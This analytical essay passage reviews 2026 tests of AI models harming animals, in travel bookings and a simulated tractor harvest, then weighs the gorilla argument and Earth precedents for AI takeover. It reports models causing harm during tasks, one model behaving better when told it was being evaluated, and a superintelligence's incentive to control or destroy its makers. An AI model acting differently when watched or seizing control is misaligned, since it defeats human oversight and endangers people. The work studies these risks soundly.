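Two tests from 2026 examined models' choices instead of their opinions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. In one of the 13 situations, a customer in Seville wanted an authentic local spectacle, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time across all the situations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the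 two worst did so 19% of the time.

These scores partly reflect obedience, since the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to the request. They also didn't test human travel agents, who might have booked the bullfight too. When the instructions described the agency as an ethical company that cared about animals, the models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often. The models were also more careful about activities whose public coverage focuses on animal welfare. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. The models seem to be repeating what people have written more than working out what dolphins would want.

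In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) gave nine models control of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 of about 200 units of fuel. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls.

In one version, the instructions said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, without saying what was moral. Models then ran over the animal in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). In a version that didn't mention morality, Terra ran over every animal it met, and every model with usable results ran over at least 84%.

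The researchers also switched off the step in which two of the models reason before answering.

| Share of encounters in which the model ran over the animal | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions mention morality, reasoning on | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Instructions mention morality, reasoning off | 94.3% | 60.9% |
| No mention of morality, reasoning on | 98.4% | 91.0% |
| No mention of morality, reasoning off | 100.0% | 98.3% |

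Reasoning led the models to save many animals when they had a moral aim, but very few when they didn't. Hume would have predicted roughly this, since the models used reason to serve an aim that reason didn't supply. It also suggests that greater ability could sometimes benefit weaker beings, because a more able system may better understand what its moral aims require.

The moral aim was easy to weaken. Adding four lines about how to drive the tractor, with no mention of animals, raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 ran over animals from about 3% to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are worth money.

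A simulated pig can't suffer, and some models' reasoning included remarks that they were playing a game. The instructions were to act as though the shift were real, but there was reason to doubt that it was. The high rates are therefore weaker evidence of indifference to real animals than they first appear.

Training can also change a model's apparent concern without making it more or less intelligent. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 invented documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the documents contained far more relevant text, and the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) finds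 that even the phrasing of training passages can shift a model's position. These results fit the orthogonality thesis better than the hope that intelligence brings concern.

### From test scores to conduct with power

A good answer to a moral question shows that a model can identify what people would regard as a good answer, but not what it would give up to act on it. People's answers have the same limitation. The travel study cites research in which tourists said they cared about animals but kept choosing attractions that harmed them.

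Tests of conduct are more informative, but their results can conflict too. Four models took both the travel test and the tractor test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on one and worst on the other. Avoiding a harm that nobody has mentioned seems to be a different ability from giving something up to avoid an obvious one.

Models may also behave better when they think someone is judging them. In one set of tractor runs, Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 19% of animals. The rate fell to 10% when the model was told that the shift was an evaluation, and to below 1% when it was told that its treatment of animals would affect the score.

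People could also retrain all these models or switch them off, so none of them was in the position Hume asked about, that of a party that never suffers for what it does. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. It shows that a capable system can understand a harm and cause it anyway, whereas a high score could come from concern, obedience or caution.

A low score still doesn't show that a model would treat humans badly if it could. Developers put much more effort into teaching models to protect people than to protect pigs, and the models in the boat test favoured humans more strongly than people did. It is much harder to test whether that preference would last in a system that nobody could correct, because the system would have to believe it was in that position.

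## How far precedents on Earth apply to alien or artificial minds

Nobody can test how a superior intelligence would behave once humans could no longer correct it, so writers look for similar cases on Earth, but they draw opposite conclusions from them. Some expect humans to end up like gorillas, which survive only where people let them. Others point out that people leave most species alone.

### Two arguments from precedent

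Writers on AI call the pessimistic version the second species argument. As AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* presents it, humans dominate other animals mainly through better cognitive abilities. On this argument, AI's abilities will be even better, so humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2015 to answer people who would switch a dangerous machine off. He argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reason to switch humanity off, but humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be much better at this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the comparison as a two-sentence explanation of the danger, but admits it is "very far from airtight logic".

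AI Impacts notes that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are much cleverer than moths but don't rule over them. Only humans have ever dominated all other species, so the link between intelligence and dominance rests on a single case.

Human power may also come more from culture than from individual brains. A person alone in a forest without tools could not dominate a gorilla. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning writes in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006) that durable technology flourished only tens of thousands of years after modern humans appeared, probably because of a worsening climate and changing social patterns. Many groups with the same mental abilities continued to hunt and gather with simple tools until recently.

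This changes the explanation more than the conclusion, because AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, and one system can pass on everything it has learned by copying itself, which no human teacher can do. But it offers some comfort. If the decisive step was learning to build on the knowledge of earlier generations, humans, unlike gorillas, have already taken it. Humans facing a superintelligence might then be less like gorillas and more like the Japanese facing American warships, although Spanish colonization devastated the Taíno, who also had a culture.

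Optimists argue from how encounters between species usually end. People ignore plankton, swim away from jellyfish, and look after honeybees because bees pollinate crops. Even predators sometimes hold back. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young alone. In a 2015 study, Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues found that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts among the monkeys, but in only 25% elsewhere. Optimists infer that if peaceful outcomes vastly outnumber extinctions, a meeting between humans and an AI with conflicting goals will probably end peacefully too.

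Greater capability doesn't necessarily undermine this argument, because it makes a weaker species easier to avoid or cooperate with, as well as easier to destroy, though not necessarily at the same rate. The enormous growth in human capability offers a rough test. In 2015 Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues estimated that vertebrate species had disappeared over the previous century at up to 100 times the natural background rate. People also became much better at protecting species during that century, but not enough to offset the damage.

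The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about control and the other about survival. Gorillas haven't died out, but their survival depends on what humans decide. Even if the optimistic argument is right and humans survive, they could still lose control of their future.

### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Humanity's estimated chance of survival depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to make the estimate. Humanity belongs to several classes, since it is a species, a large mammal (the average adult weighs about 62 kilograms) and a kind of human. The table shows how other members of these classes have fared alongside *Homo sapiens*.

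| Reference class | Period | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| All known species | Since about 1500 | Between 87% and 99.96% |
| Mammals over 44 kilograms | Roughly the last 50,000 years | About 50% |
| Plant-eating mammals of a tonne or more | Roughly the last 50,000 years | 19% (11 of 57) |
| Other human species | Roughly the last 100,000 years | None of at least four |

The range for all known species comes from a 2022 review by Robert Cowie and colleagues. The official Red List listed 882 species as extinct since about 1500, or 0.04% of about 2 million known species. But it covers few invertebrates, and they thought the true loss could be 7.5–13%. Anthony Barnosky reported in 2008 that about half of all mammal species over 44 kilograms had died out. The figures for the largest plant-eaters come from Svenning and colleagues. The four human species are the Neanderthals, the Denisovans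 of Asia, and two small species from islands in Indonesia and the Philippines. Nobody knows whether modern humans met all four. Some Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA survives in people today.

The same encounter can therefore look almost safe or almost hopeless before anyone has considered what the stronger party wants. Averaging the classes doesn't solve the problem. If $s_k$ is the share that survived in class $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight someone gives that class, the estimated chance of survival is

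$$P=\sum_k w_k s_k .$$

Suppose the survival rates are 90% for all species, 50% for large mammals and 0% for other humans. Someone who weights these classes 80%, 10% and 10% gets a 77% chance of survival, while someone who weights them 10%, 10% and 80% gets 14%. The survival rates can't show which weights are right.

The cases also cover different lengths of time. Even a loss of 10% of species every 500 years would leave only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of them after 50,000 years. And the cases aren't independent, because *Homo sapiens* was the stronger party in all of them. They are better evidence of how our species behaves than of how stronger parties behave in general.

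The count of all species is the most reassuring, but probably the most misleading. Most known species are insects and other small creatures that need little of what people need. Suppose humans compete for land or food with 100 species out of 1,000, and only 20 of those 100 survive. If 895 of the other 900 survive, the overall survival rate is 91.5%, but the rate among species that compete with humans is only 20%.

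An AI on Earth would need electricity, metals and land, as humans do, so humans would be among its competitors. If biologists discovered another million species of beetle, the overall survival rate among species would probably rise, but humans would be no safer.

Lists of examples can mislead too. In *Stranger danger*, Hickman and Boatright (2017) sort past encounters by how closely the two sides were related and whether either had human-level intelligence. They also mention the moa, giant flightless birds that Polynesian settlers wiped out in New Zealand. But their table lists "tragic encounters", so it can't show how often encounters end in tragedy. Its most informative entry is "no data", for encounters between two intelligent but unrelated species, a category that would include aliens and arguably AI.

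### Where the precedents differ

Both sides in colonial encounters were human, so they could learn each other's languages, pity each other and have children together. Denning told The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, in 2010 that Europe's arrival in the Americas was a cataclysm but not a complete obliteration, and that the survivors and the Europeans formed friendships, intermarried and slowly merged their societies. Hickman and Boatright object that extinct peoples can't dispute this, although one of their examples is the Tasmanians, who have living descendants. Aliens couldn't intermarry with humans and might not pity them, so the colonial cases may be too hopeful a guide in this respect.

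Europeans could infect Native Americans with smallpox and measles because both belonged to the same species. Alien microbes would probably be poorly adapted to human bodies, and an AI has no microbes of its own, so the colonial cases overstate the risk of accidental infection. An AI could still deliberately design a disease.

Natural selection shaped the stronger party in all of these precedents. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that the precedents are therefore a poor guide to AI, because natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Developers and customers decide which AI systems succeed, much as breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they mostly want friendly ones. By this reasoning, aliens would be more dangerous than AI because they would have evolved. Hickman and Boatright are less sure, because aliens might have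 evolved among much less aggressive creatures than those on Earth.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition among companies and armies is a form of natural selection that will make AI systems selfish. The comparison with dogs has other weaknesses. Human Progress quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on visible traits, and developers who reward good behaviour in tests have a similar problem. Breeders also remained stronger than their dogs, so they could correct mistakes over many generations.

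Natural selection also produced parental love and pity, so a mind that it didn't shape might lack human kindness as well as human aggression. Such a mind would probably be less likely to want power for its own sake, but it could still have other reasons to seek it. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, for example, has no instinct to dominate but robs banks to get resources for playing chess.

None of the weaker parties in these precedents designed the stronger one. Gorillas had no influence over what humans came to value, whereas humans choose how to train an AI and can refuse to release one they distrust. This is probably the most important difference, and it should make the outcome better than the precedents suggest if the training works. But humans who can build one superintelligence can build another, which gives the first a reason to control or destroy them.

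Tasmania's colonists crossed the world for grassland. Aliens able to cross interstellar space could probably find energy and metals around uninhabited stars, so they would have less reason to take what a weaker species needs. A new AI would be more like the colonists, because it would start out on Earth and use the same land and power stations as people.

The capability gap may also be far wider than in any encounter between human societies. The physicist Stephen Hawking expected an alien visit to go much as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. In that encounter, Spanish weapons were at most a few thousand years ahead of those of the Taíno. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) suggests that a civilisation a million years ahead might have no real interest in humans, and that humans might not recognise it.

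A wider gap between the two parties makes some colonial outcomes less likely, because the weaker party is less useful as a worker or trading partner and has less chance of catching up, as Japan did. The main remaining possibilities are deliberate protection and indifference, and indifference may be harmless or fatal. The wider gap makes the outcome more extreme, but not clearly better or worse.

Contact with aliens might also consist only of messages. A set of recommendations in NASA's *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication* advised the agency to concentrate on cases in which ideas passed between cultures, rather than on physical encounters. In one such case, western Europeans learned a great deal from Greek and Arabic scholarship in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries without losing their land. This makes distant contact look safer than a visit, but it is no reason to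 think an AI on Earth would be safe.

### Whether anyone can predict the outcome

Some scholars doubt that precedents can support any prediction. Denning (2013), in *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented*, argued that analogies with culture contact on Earth may be "essentially useless or perhaps worse than useless". The historian Steven Dick (2013), in *The Societal Impact of Extraterrestrial Life*, summarises her argument that writers often get the history wrong, and that even a better account might not help because the details of a past encounter are unlikely to recur in a new one.

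Her 2006 paper describes an early example of speculation going too far. In 1698 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds, and from clouds he inferred rain, plants, animals and reasoning beings, and eventually war, commerce and astronomy. If each step in a ten-step chain had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all ten were right would be about 11%.

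Dick replies that analogies are meant to lay out possible scenarios, not to predict which will happen, and that Denning is attacking a straw man. He adds that archaeology relies heavily on analogy and still thrives. He is right when analogies are only used to list scenarios. But Denning's criticism does apply to Hawking, who said what he thought would happen, and to Diamond, who once wrote that aliens would "surely" treat humans as humans have treated others.

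Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, goes further and claims to prove that nobody can know before detecting aliens whether contact would help or harm humanity. Haqq-Misra, who was one of Baum's co-authors in 2011, wanted to know whether humans should send messages to the stars. He writes the value of doing so as

$$U_M=p_d\langle M\rangle-C ,$$

where $p_d$ is the probability that aliens detect humanity, $\langle M\rangle$ is the expected value of their response, and $C$ is the cost of transmitting. The dispute is mostly over whether $\langle M\rangle$ is positive or negative.

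Haqq-Misra's proof uses the halting problem, the problem of finding one method that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that stops once it has worked out whether contact would be good or bad. He argues that predicting whether this program will stop is the halting problem, so nobody can settle whether contact would be good or bad.

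Haqq-Misra's proof runs in the wrong direction, because it shows only that his question resembles one case of the halting problem. Many cases are easy. Anyone can tell, for example, that a program that prints "hello" and then ends will stop. To prove that his question is at least as hard as the halting problem, he would have to show that a method for answering it would also solve the halting problem.

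He gives a better reason in *The policy implications of active SETI*, a 2023 interview with The Planetary Society. He says people can't predict how a species will respond if they know nothing about it, and that those who expect the worst are partly projecting human history onto it. This seems right about aliens, though even inconclusive evidence can change the odds. It applies less to AI, because developers can study a system while it is still weaker than they are, even if they can't be sure how it would behave with more power.

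Not knowing whether contact would help or harm us also leaves open whether we should transmit. Haqq-Misra describes three policies. People who assume contact would be harmful should not transmit, while those who assume it would be beneficial should transmit if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The neutral policy, which he favours, sets the expected value of contact, $\langle M\rangle$, to zero, so only the cost matters. But this is also an assumption, and it doesn't account for how people view risk. An even chance of a huge benefit or an equally huge disaster also averages zero, and many people would refuse that gamble even if transmitting cost nothing.

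### Mechanisms instead of frequencies

Past frequencies are most useful for forecasting events that recur. According to an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, wars, famines and pandemics have happened often enough for people to say how common they are, whereas unprecedented events are harder to forecast. But people can sometimes predict something new if they understand its causes. Nobody had set off an atomic bomb before July 1945, but physicists had good reason to expect the first one to work because they understood chain reactions.

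In a 2006 paper, Denning warns that "the graph is not the mechanism", meaning that plotting a historical trend doesn't explain it. Without knowing what produced a pattern and under what conditions, nobody can tell whether it will continue, let alone whether it applies to other species. But researchers do understand some mechanisms well enough to say what conditions they require.

| Mechanism on Earth | What it requires | Would it carry over? |
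|---|---|---|
| Epidemics after contact | Bodies that the same microbes can infect | Probably not |
| Taking a weaker party's land | A goal that needs the land, and nothing to restrain it | Yes, for aliens or AI with such a goal |
| Preventive war | A weaker party that may catch up, and nobody to enforce promises | Yes, if the stronger party sees a threat |
| Replacing workers with machines | A cheaper substitute | Yes |
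| Pity for the weak | Feelings or values that extend to outsiders | Unknown |
| Breaking rules that protect the weak | A stronger party whose members want different things | Yes for a divided civilisation, no for a single unified AI |

Three scholars of Indigenous studies describe an expedition whose backers had different aims in Live Science's *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn* (2023). By their account, the Royal Society sent Captain Cook to Tahiti in 1768 to observe Venus and forbade any colonial engagements, but the Crown ordered him to map and claim territory on the way home. The scholars accept that nobody can know how contact with aliens would go, but this kind of conflict between backers doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans. If alien scientists promised to leave humanity alone, their promise would give us little protection unless they also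 controlled whoever paid for the ships.

Mechanisms can also work against each other. In Tasmania, demand for grazing land outweighed pity, while in modern Europe greater tolerance has allowed wolves to return. Knowing that both mechanisms exist doesn't show which would prevail in a different kind of mind.

Nor does a mechanism show how likely its conditions are. Let $c$ be the condition that the stronger party needs what humanity has and doesn't care about humans, and let $E$ be the elimination of humanity. Then

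$$\Pr(E)=\Pr(c)\Pr(E\mid c)+\Pr(\text{not }c)\Pr(E\mid\text{not }c) .$$

Suppose, for illustration, that elimination has an 80% chance if the condition holds and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the condition has a 10% chance of holding should then put the chance of elimination at 12.5%, and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance should put it at 72.5%. The two still disagree widely, but about what the stronger party would want and need rather than about whether humans are more like gorillas or plankton. If the stronger party is an AI, they can investigate its wants and needs.
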